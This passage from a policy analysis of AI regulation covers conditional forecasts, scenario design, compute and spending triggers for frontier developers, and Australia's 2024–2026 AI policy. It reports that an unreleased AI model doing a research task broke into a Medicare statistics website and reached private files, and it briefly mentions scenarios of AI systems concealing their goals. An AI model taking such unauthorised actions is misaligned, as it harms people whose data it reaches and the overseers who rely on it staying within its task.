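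*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports participants' median forecasts. One policy would have restricted the programming interfaces (APIs) through which software uses a language model, to prevent AI agents from repeatedly improving themselves. Participants put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% without the restrictions, 67% with them, and 60% if publishing powerful American models were also banned. They gave the API restrictions only a 7% chance of being in place by 2027.

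On average, only five or six people answered each question, and with five, the median is one person's answer. Aldred advised at the time against treating the workshop's figures as authoritative, and they are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful, and the Forecasting Research Institute now develops its own conditional forecasts to compare policies.

The 90% and 67% figures compare futures in which the restrictions exist with futures in which they don't. Those futures may differ in other ways, so the restrictions themselves would not necessarily reduce the chance by 23 percentage points. For example, governments often pass strict laws because something has gone wrong. The workshop's participants expected this, giving a 30% chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, against 10% if it did not.

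An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an early AI incident, and that a law passes 30% of the time after an incident and 10% of the time otherwise. Because an incident is a sign that AI is dangerous, the chance of later serious harm without the law is 40% if there has been an incident and 5% if there hasn't. The law reduces each chance by a quarter, to 30% and 3.75%.

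| | Futures with the law | Futures without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Share that had an early incident | 75% | 44% |
| Chance of serious harm | 23% | 20% |

Serious harm is more likely in the futures with the law (23%) than in those without it (20%), even though the law always reduces the risk. This is because three-quarters of the futures with the law had an incident, compared with fewer than half of the others. An honest, accurate forecaster would report these figures, and a careless reader would conclude that the law did harm.

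The law can also get too much credit. A government that passes a strict law may be more careful in general, and may hire better inspectors and fund more safety research. Harm would then be rarer in futures with the law partly for those reasons. We can't tell from the 90% and 67% figures which error is larger.

Organisers can reduce this problem by describing the situation just before the vote, including any incidents, and asking what happens if the bill then passes or fails by a single vote. The two futures should then be nearly identical apart from the law. Scenarios also help, because forecasters can estimate the harm with and without the law in Open Frontier and then in Take-Off. Even with good questions, only one of the two forecasts can ever be checked. If a policy has a 7% chance of passing, the forecast that assumes it passes will be tested about one time in fourteen.

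### How the choice of futures can decide the result

CFG built its futures from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up its own development. These allow 2⁹ = 512 sets of answers, and the team used its judgement to discard most of them. CFG says it left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy and the team wanted a manageable number of futures. That is a reasonable choice for a report about preparing for danger. But a government that used this set to test limits on open-weight models would leave out the case where those limits do the most damage for the least benefit.

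The British set has a similar gap. Its only future with very fast progress also has AI systems that conceal their goals and a race in which developers neglect safety. The set has no future in which AI advances just as fast but remains under control. In such a future, a strict act might delay medical breakthroughs for little gain in safety. Strict rules will therefore tend to look better in this set than in a more varied one.

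Leaving out a possible future can also favour the middle option. In the regret table, the law with a trigger works as intended when progress is fast. Suppose we add a third future in which progress is fast but the dangerous model never meets the trigger. The loss is still 20 under existing law and 9 under the strict act, but it is 21 under the law with a trigger, because the country has paid for that law and gained nothing. The largest regret for the law with a trigger rises from 3 to 12, so it falls from first place to last.

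Weighting the scenarios by probability limits the effect of such an addition. If fast progress has a 40% chance and the trigger fails in one in ten of those cases, the law with a trigger still has the lowest expected loss, at about 7.0, compared with 7.2 for the strict act and 9.2 for existing law. If the trigger fails in one in five of those cases, the expected loss for the law with a trigger rises to about 7.3, and the strict act becomes the better option. The trigger's reliability then matters more than a small change in the chance of fast progress.

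Opponents of an option should write at least one of the futures it is tested against, because its supporters are rarely the best at imagining how it could fail. That future should meet the same standard of plausibility as the rest. Opponents of relying on existing law might describe a future in which one agency's slow review leaves a new danger unregulated for two years, while opponents of a strict act might describe one in which AI progress stalls and small companies spend years complying with rules written for a danger that never materialises.

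## A worked comparison: what should bring a developer under the rules

Suppose the officials drafting Australia's AI bill have decided what frontier developers must do: publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and let independent evaluators test their models. They still need a regulatory trigger to determine which developers have these duties. The trigger could be training compute, model capability, company size or a combination. Industry and government mostly agree that the law should single out the most advanced AI, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes, but they define it in different ways. Every option here carries the same duties, so any difference between them comes from the trigger.

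Foreign laws already bind the largest developers, so the baseline should include those laws. An Australian trigger would add the most protection if it also covered developers that foreign laws do not.

### The triggers in current law

Under *Art 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. Developers can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a lower figure, 10²³ operations, helps identify which models are general-purpose.

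California's rules depend first on training compute and then on the developer's revenue. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue together with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI.

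The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two numbers and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original version covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also reached some small models produced by distillation, which means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The cut-off for those was $5 million of compute (JD Supra, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). An amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and the new definitions do not mention distillation.

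| Law | Condition for any duties on frontier models | Condition for the full duties | Who can update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | The same | The Commission, without a new act |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million as well | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
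| RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million as well | The legislature, after yearly advice from a new state office |

The EU has the quickest legal route to a new threshold but has been slow to use it. By July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In February 2026, an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis (2026), *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*. In April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI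 model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). An analyst should therefore not rate the EU design as fully adaptable just because the law allows the threshold to be changed quickly.

California's yearly review has a different problem. When the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These requirements are sensible, but they favour compute and company size over capability, because nobody knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do.

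### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. Its unit, FLOP, is easy to confuse with FLOPS, which engineers use for operations per second.

For a standard language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

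Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU threshold but about a third of California's. In the EU, the developer would have to notify the Commission and either accept the systemic-risk duties or argue that they should not apply to it. In California, the model would not count as a frontier model. It would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the state's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

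The annexes to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover a hardware-based estimate of training compute, which a regulator can use to check a developer's figure. For example, 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 104 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of its maximum speed. A developer that reported that total but rented those chips for a year would need to explain the difference.

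The calculation gets harder near the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and then improves the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. If the later stages take 20% of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶, just over California's threshold. Both American laws count this later training, but neither definition settles every question that *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises about the count, such as how to treat the computation when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, restarts a failed run from a saved copy, or tries a new technique that turns out not to help. Each state could answer these questions differently, and a company close to the threshold has an incentive to choose the answer that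 keeps it below.

### Does capability follow training compute?

A compute trigger is based on the assumption that the models trained with the most compute are also the most capable, which was reasonable when legislators chose the thresholds. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes a strong correlation between compute and capability, though only "for a given type of AI model". It adds that compute is fairly easy to measure and that a high threshold automatically spares small developers. Caputo (2025) explains that if pretraining drives progress, a government can watch who is buying the necessary resources, predict roughly what the next model will be able to do, and prepare. Caputo argues that this approach is in trouble because companies are finding other ways to make models more capable.

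One of these is to let a model reason for longer when somebody uses it. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token it writes. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. None of these operations count towards the trigger. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed that longer reasoning could bring large gains in mathematics and programming. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in those subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure may be wrong. A model of that size would have needed about 167 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁶ operations, so o1-mini was very probably below the threshold.

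In the British cyber tests, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached its token limit. Its training compute did not change during an attempt, so a regulator could not have used that figure to predict how far the model would get.

Reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and capability in a different way. Legislators first wrote compute thresholds when pretraining took about 99% of a model's training compute. By 2025 observers put the later stages at 10–20%, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. The American laws count both, so the shift matters mainly if an operation adds more capability in one stage than in another. Many people in the industry expected reinforcement learning to bring large gains for comparatively little compute. If they are right, two models with the same total could differ greatly in what they can do.

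Distillation is probably the worst case for a compute trigger. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, many of them written by a much stronger model. This takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-eightieth of California's threshold, even if the small model has picked up much of the large one's skill. The EU's guidelines address part of this problem by including the original model's compute in the test for whether a distilled model is general-purpose, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. But a regulator can apply this rule only if it knows which model was the original, and a company that copied a rival's model without permission is unlikely to disclose that.

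Under a related EU rule, a company that significantly changes somebody else's model takes on the duties of a provider, and the guidelines suggest checking whether it used more than a third of the original training compute to modify it, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the invented model above, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a company could add a dangerous skill with far less.

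Finally, training a model to a given capability takes less compute as methods improve. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary models would keep getting larger, and more of them would cross the threshold. An unchanged threshold would then cover too many harmless models and leave out too many dangerous ones, and raising or lowering it would reduce one error but increase the other.

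Training compute still distinguishes frontier models from most AI software, but it has become a much poorer guide to which of two advanced models is more dangerous. Officials who want to rely on it anyway should at least state their assumption in a form that evidence can disprove, such as "No model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself." To test this, evaluators would have to run small and distilled models on the same ranges as the large ones, with equally generous token limits. Some of the older models in the British tests had lower limits.

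### What 166 experts thought

The largest survey on this question, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024, just as the first reasoning models appeared. It asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, meaning points above which a developer should take further precautions. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 people, and 166 responded. A public consultation, open from July to 1 October, drew another 45 participants.

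Averages run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
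| Training compute should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Experts disagreed more about whether to use training compute at all than about any other statement. They agreed more that, if a government does use it, passing the threshold should lead to a risk assessment (0.97) and to notifying an independent public body (0.79), but should not settle whether the model is too dangerous. In the consultation, 26 participants wanted compute thresholds only alongside other kinds of threshold, 3 thought compute was sufficient, and 4 strongly opposed using it. The EU's rebuttable presumption fits these views better than a fixed cut-off does.

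Respondents from the private sector tended to disagree that compute should be used to single out systems for scrutiny (an average of −0.17), while everyone else tended to agree (0.79). All five averages that Schuett and colleagues give for the private sector are whole multiples of one-twelfth, and all five for the others are whole multiples of one thirty-third, which suggests that the comparison may use answers from only 12 people and 33 people. With groups that small, the difference would be weak evidence that companies were protecting themselves.

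Another limitation of the survey is that it asked at length about thresholds for models but very little about thresholds for companies. Some participants complained about this focus, and the researchers acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that thresholds should depend on the properties of models. The experts' low enthusiasm for compute is therefore not evidence that they support a company-based trigger. They did agree that there should be other types of threshold (0.94), which could include a company-based one.

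### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, regardless of their models' characteristics. They offer sample wording, with an illustrative threshold, that would cover anyone who spent over $1 billion on research and development (R&D) for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They take no position on what the resulting duties should be, and say they may disagree about the details. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

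Their best argument is that many of the dangers come from the company and not from any one model. Foreign spies might steal a valuable training method. An employee might sabotage the systems that check models for dangerous behaviour. A developer might use an unreleased model to help build the next one, without noticing that it is unreliable. A rule about models that pass some technical line covers these dangers poorly, if at all. American regulators regulate many banks and insurers as whole companies for similar reasons, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. But a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve medicines one at a time.

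A company-based trigger also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model must define how large a change makes a model new. Under a company-based rule, the developer could instead report at fixed intervals on any new dangerous capabilities it has found across its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize capability triggers more strongly. If a dangerous test result brings a company under the rules, the company has a good reason not to run the test. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and researchers still disagree about which properties matter. This is a strong objection to relying on developers to test themselves, but a much weaker one if a public body runs the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept in a footnote that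 a carefully drafted trigger for clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable.

The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to divide the spending among several companies. Courts and regulators already deal with this kind of evasion in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one, and SB 53 already combines the revenue of affiliates. An attempt would also be easy to notice, because there are perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier.

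The more serious objection is that the threshold misses small developers. If a company that spends $50 million can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold will not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still need their own rules even then, which is true, but they concede that they have no very good answer for everyone else. California's legislators saw the same gap and wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

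Measuring spending is also harder than the paper suggests. A developer that buys a $3 billion data centre for research could count the whole cost in the first year, which puts it well over the threshold, or spread it over five years at $600 million a year, which could leave it under. It would also have to divide the cost of shared staff and chips between research and serving customers. Revenue is easier to check because companies already report it to the tax office, but it lags behind spending. A start-up that has raised $5 billion and spent $2 billion on training but has no revenue yet would escape the full duties in California, even if its model were the best in the world.

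### Scoring the triggers

The five criteria are how accurately the trigger picks out dangerous developers, how easy it is to measure, how hard it is to evade, how cheap it is for companies and the regulator, and how long it stays up to date. Accuracy here means accuracy on the day the law starts, assuming everyone reports honestly, so that no weakness is counted twice.

The marks out of ten are invented, but guided by the evidence above. Measured capability gets 7 for accuracy because it is closest to the harm, and 3 for measurement because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. The combined trigger in the last row covers any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI R&D, plus any other developer that the regulator designates because of what its model can do.

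| Trigger | Accuracy | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Low cost | Stays up to date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Compute and revenue, as in SB 53 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Measured capability | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.4 |
| R&D spending | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | **7.2** |
| R&D spending, or designation | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7.0 |

R&D spending scores at least as well as both compute-based triggers on every criterion, so neither can rank above it under any weighting. The combined trigger likewise beats measured capability on every criterion. With these scores, either R&D spending or the combined trigger (the last two rows) always ranks first, however the minister weights the criteria.

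The choice between R&D spending and the combined trigger depends on the weights. With equal weights, R&D spending is slightly ahead. The combined trigger scores higher if accuracy gets more than about 27% of the weight and the other criteria share the rest equally. The lead under equal weights is also questionable because the measurement and cost columns partly describe the same weakness. A trigger that is hard to measure costs more to run. Merging the two columns into one criterion puts the combined trigger ahead, 7.25 to 7.0.

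A supporter of compute would object to these marks, since CSET and others consider compute easy to measure, and accounting could make R&D spending figures unreliable. Suppose measurement gets 9 for both compute-based triggers, 6 for R&D spending and 5 for the combined trigger. California's design then comes first only if a legislator gives ease of measurement more than 40% of the weight, with the other criteria sharing the rest, and so values it above almost any purpose the measurement serves.

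How well R&D spending works as a trigger depends heavily on who will be able to build dangerous models. As long as building one takes billions of dollars, a spending threshold covers nearly every developer able to do it, and the power to designate others will rarely be used. If the ability spreads to small developers, as in the British Open Frontier scenario, R&D spending's score of 6 for accuracy is too high. If that score is lowered to 4, the combined trigger ranks first under equal weights.

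The power to designate is then like insurance. Suppose that employing evaluators to look for dangerous models outside the big companies costs A$20 million a year, and that in a year when such a model appears, catching it early prevents A$1 billion of harm. The power pays for itself if the chance of such a year is above 2%. Designation prevents far less harm if the model is open-weight and already public. If it prevented only A$100 million of harm, the chance would have to be above 20%.

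That makes the timing of a designation as important as the power itself. Australian officials could require any developer above a modest compute threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵, to notify the regulator before release, with no other duty. The surveyed experts were fairly comfortable with using compute in this limited way. The threshold would still miss the small distilled model, so the regulator would also need to act on tips from rival companies, researchers and foreign institutes. The bill could set a date for reviewing the spending figure, and require an earlier review if any model from a company below that figure takes over a test network the regulator specified in advance.

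## What a government can conclude from an assessment

Australia's real AI bill has a less orderly history than the hypothetical one in that comparison. In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses of AI, with general-purpose models named on the high-risk list (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). Treasurer Jim Chalmers was more cautious. After a government productivity roundtable in August 2025, he promised a gap analysis "to see whether we can meet our objectives with existing legislation" or whether Australia needed one overarching bill (Dudley-Nicholson, *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*). Good Ancestors published its stress test the same week.

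### From a gap analysis to a regulator

In the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing law. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) reported that work on the ten mandatory guardrails had stopped for the time being. The plan's safety chapter, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, cites separate reviews of particular laws, including one by the Treasury that found consumers had the same strong protections for AI products as for any others. The chapter doesn't compare existing law with the overarching bill that Chalmers had mentioned. Regulators were to report any gaps to the new AI Safety Institute, and the government promised to intervene if more regulation proved necessary.

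Experts were divided on the National AI Plan. In comments collected in Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), the law professor Niloufer Selvadurai welcomed an approach based on gap analysis, while the computer scientist Joseph Davis thought the plan was weakest on known and emerging risks. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called reliance on old legislation "a structural gamble" because some risks cut across privacy, employment, competition and security law.

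The government repeated its position on 1 April 2026, when it finally answered the Senate committee. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026) lists A$29.8 million over four years for the AI Safety Institute and states that the Institute "will not be a regulator".

Three and a half months later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*. Most of the detail was about where companies could build data centres, how much power and water these would use, and artists' control over their work. But he also said that responding to AI sector by sector was no longer enough, and set up an Office of AI to coordinate ministers. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that a consultation paper in September added safety conditions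 for training frontier models, including incident reporting.

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes Australian Medicare statistics and reached private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then led a rapid review. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for a safety regulator.

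*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six planned duties for AI companies. They would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage major risks, report incidents, allow independent assessment, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as the rules change with the technology. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

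Existing law is still relevant. In July ministers also promised a digital duty of care, privacy reform and a look at consumer law (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*). Neely describes the result as a series of obligations, each with its own timetable. A parliamentary committee reviewing whether existing laws are adequate was due to report on 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government therefore moved towards new law in 2026 before that review was due.

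### Did either assessment change the decision?

The December plan matched the Productivity Commission's advice, but the advice may not have led to it. The Commission's final report came out 17 days after the plan, so it can't have been the cause. The interim report came early enough, and Chalmers's promise of a gap analysis is some evidence that ministers had absorbed it. But any of three other factors might have been enough to explain the plan: ministers were already backing away from an act that August, the minister who had proposed the guardrails had left the job, and the technology industry was lobbying against an act.

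The influence of the stress test is even harder to establish. The duties announced in November closely resemble the stress test's recommendations, but they also resemble California's SB 53, the 2024 guardrails, and what several companies already do voluntarily. When many people recommend the same thing, its adoption is weak evidence of whom the government listened to. Neither the plan's safety chapter nor Albanese's speech mentions either assessment, although ministers also rely on unpublished briefings.

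The Medicare incident clearly influenced the November announcement, since the government gave it as the reason. It can't explain the July speech, because OpenAI had not yet told the government about it. In July, Albanese argued that the government had bargaining power because AI companies need Australian land and energy, so it should set its terms before they build.

Internal briefings or interviews with officials could show more about how the assessments influenced the government. Until somebody publishes them, it is fair to conclude that both assessments were available to the government and that nobody outside it knows how much influence either had. Influence would not be evidence of quality, since a bad report can persuade ministers.

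The incident is more useful as a test of the two methods. The model was still in training, and nobody in Australia was using it. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review describe the model as carrying out an internet research task. A gap analysis that goes through the uses of AI one at a time could easily have missed the incident, while the stress test had a category for unauthorised actions by agents.

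But the Productivity Commission's scheme describes the legal problem well, as a gap in which the law covers a harm yet may not apply when AI causes it. According to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), it was unclear in November whether the breach had broken any of Australia's existing laws against hacking. One fix the rapid review suggests is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop the harm.

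### The evidence dilemma

Throughout this period the government had to choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting while harm might occur, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Waiting is especially risky if capabilities jump suddenly, because there may be no time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes partial solutions, such as precautions that take effect only when new evidence of danger appears, or requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

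Australia waited, and this time the harm was small. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor. The government learned that an AI agent could get into one of its systems and that the developer might take three months to disclose it. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one.

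A government can't count on learning about the next danger with so little harm. If the first clear evidence of a danger is a disaster, a government that waits for that evidence will act too late to prevent the disaster.

### Four positions on acting under uncertainty

The Productivity Commission wants governments to look for gaps in existing law before making new law, which puts the burden of proof on people who want new law. This stops governments from regulating a product only because it is called AI. But some gaps are hard to prove without information that only developers have, and developers may have no duty to provide it.

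Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) start from that weakness in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. In their view, the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for laws that would help, such as getting developers to document and report what they do.

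An invented example shows when a government would be right not to adopt a strict rule. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. If it is, the rule would prevent A$500 million of harm a year. The rule costs A$200 million a year whether or not the danger is real. Its expected value is 0.3 × A$500 million − A$200 million = −A$50 million a year, so on present evidence the government should not adopt it.

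Suppose a reporting duty costs A$20 million and reveals within a year whether the danger is real. The government then adopts the strict rule only if it is needed, which is worth 0.3 × (500 − 200) = A$90 million a year, or A$360 million over the following four years. The reporting duty would pay for itself even if it had only a one-in-eighteen chance of revealing a real danger. This calculation assumes that the danger produces a warning the country survives, and that the government acts on what it learns, which it may not do.

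*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, takes a similar view under the slogan "trust but verify". It would let developers keep building, but recommends that they disclose their safety practices, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and accept outside checks. It also argues that evidence should include modelling and experience from other industries, so a legislature needn't wait until AI has hurt people before acting. SB 53 adopted much of this but doesn't require outside audits, so California still relies more on developers' own disclosures than on independent checks.

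In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are more sceptical that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm whatever AI turns out to do. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a few tightly controlled systems could become single points of failure. Reducing uncertainty is also one of their main policy goals, which brings them closer to Casper and colleagues despite their differing views of the danger.

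The attacks that Britain's cyber agency saw in 2026 support relying on resilience, since standard security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. PM&C likewise wants agencies to replace old technology and connect fewer systems to the internet, which would also help against human attackers. Resilience is less convincing for harms that spread faster than people can respond, or that nobody recovers from.

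These positions are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. The measures the Australian government accepted in November include possible fixes to criminal law, compulsory reporting, independent assessment and stronger cyber defences, so each camp could find something it supports. The camps disagree mostly about what to do first and what to do when the evidence stays ambiguous.

### Facts and values

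Better capability evidence could narrow some of these disagreements but not others.

| Disagreement | Evidence that would help | What would remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Can small developers build dangerous models? | Tests of small models on the same ranges as the largest ones | How many dangerous models the law may acceptably miss |
| Will companies report incidents promptly without a legal duty? | A comparison of their reports with incidents that outsiders discover | How much companies may keep confidential |
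| Can ordinary security stop AI-assisted attacks? | Test ranges with active defenders, and records of real attacks | Who should pay for better defences |
| How likely is a catastrophic loss of control? | Tests and smaller incidents, though they can't give a reliable frequency | How small a chance of an irreversible disaster is acceptable |

Where to set the burden of proof is largely a question of values. Suppose a needless rule causes a loss of *c*, and failing to adopt a necessary one causes a loss of *h*. A government that wants the lowest expected loss should adopt the rule when the chance that it is necessary exceeds *c* / (*c* + *h*). If *h* is nine times *c*, the threshold is 10%. Somebody who demands 95% certainty before acting is treating a needless rule as 19 times worse than a missing one. That may be right for some rules, but it needs a justification beyond the evidence being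 inconclusive.

The formula also ignores who bears each burden. OpenAI would bear most of the cost of extra precautions in its own training runs, while an Australian agency had to deal with the break-in. Adding the two burdens together treats them as interchangeable. Many people think a company should spend more to avoid imposing a risk on strangers than the strangers' expected loss alone would justify, and tests on a cyber range cannot show whether they are right.

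Surveys can at least show what the public wants. Dudley-Nicholson reports that in a survey of more than 2,000 people for the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, 59% wanted AI to be subject to rules even if the rules limited its benefits. That is useful to a minister, but limiting the benefits could mean a slightly worse chatbot or a delayed cancer treatment, and respondents might not accept both.

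### A checklist for reading an assessment

A reader with an hour to spare can find most of the serious problems in a published assessment by asking these questions.

1. Does the headline answer the question that the researchers asked? In the publicity for the Australian stress test, it did not.
2. Could two people read the description of each option and imagine the same law?
3. What would happen without the new measure, given the foreign laws that already bind the same companies?
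4. Which claims about AI does the conclusion depend on, and how old are they? A claim without a date is probably older than it looks.
5. Who chose the uses, threats or futures, and what could that choice have left out?
6. Who made the judgements, how did they come to be chosen, and who paid? It is also worth checking for the same names elsewhere. The Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors disagreed about an AI act in 2025, but both contributed to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* that November, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) shows. Neither is a fully independent check on that update.
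7. How small a change in the numbers would change the recommendation?
8. What result would have led the authors to recommend something else? If no result would have, the assessment is advocacy with data attached. It may still be correct.

The rapid review does fairly well on the first question and badly on the sixth. PM&C led it with Services Australia, whose system the model had entered, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for cyber defence. These agencies knew the facts best, but they were also helping to judge arrangements they were part of. The defence minister then cited the review as evidence that Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world. The AI Safety Institute also helped, and the government now plans to have it assess models. None of this makes the findings wrong, and the review is quite critical of the government's coordination. Still,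 its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

The review advised the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government itself chose to commit to mandatory reporting, and the review's recommendations did not include a comparison of its costs and benefits with those of alternatives.

### Keeping an assessment current

The parts of an assessment go out of date at different rates, so a single expiry date for the whole is usually too crude. The cyber assumptions discussed earlier lasted about eight months or less. An account of legal requirements stays accurate until parliament or a court changes them. Estimates of compliance cost probably last a few years, and the weights a government gives to safety and cost may change at the next election. It takes less work to date each part separately and replace only those that have expired.

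Some events should force a new assessment before any date arrives:

- a model passes a test that the assessment assumed no model could pass
- an incident occurs that the assessment judged unlikely or never considered
- a developer publishes the weights of a model whose capabilities were previously restricted
- a foreign government adopts or repeals a law that the baseline relied on

Somebody must be responsible for noticing these events and must be able to find out about them. In the Medicare case, PM&C published its terms of reference on 24 September and the government announced its response 47 days later, much faster than the medical regulator, which took ten months from opening its consultation to reach its findings. But the breach had happened in June, so the government took longer to learn of it than to complete the review. An incident reporting duty is therefore also part of keeping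 assessments up to date.

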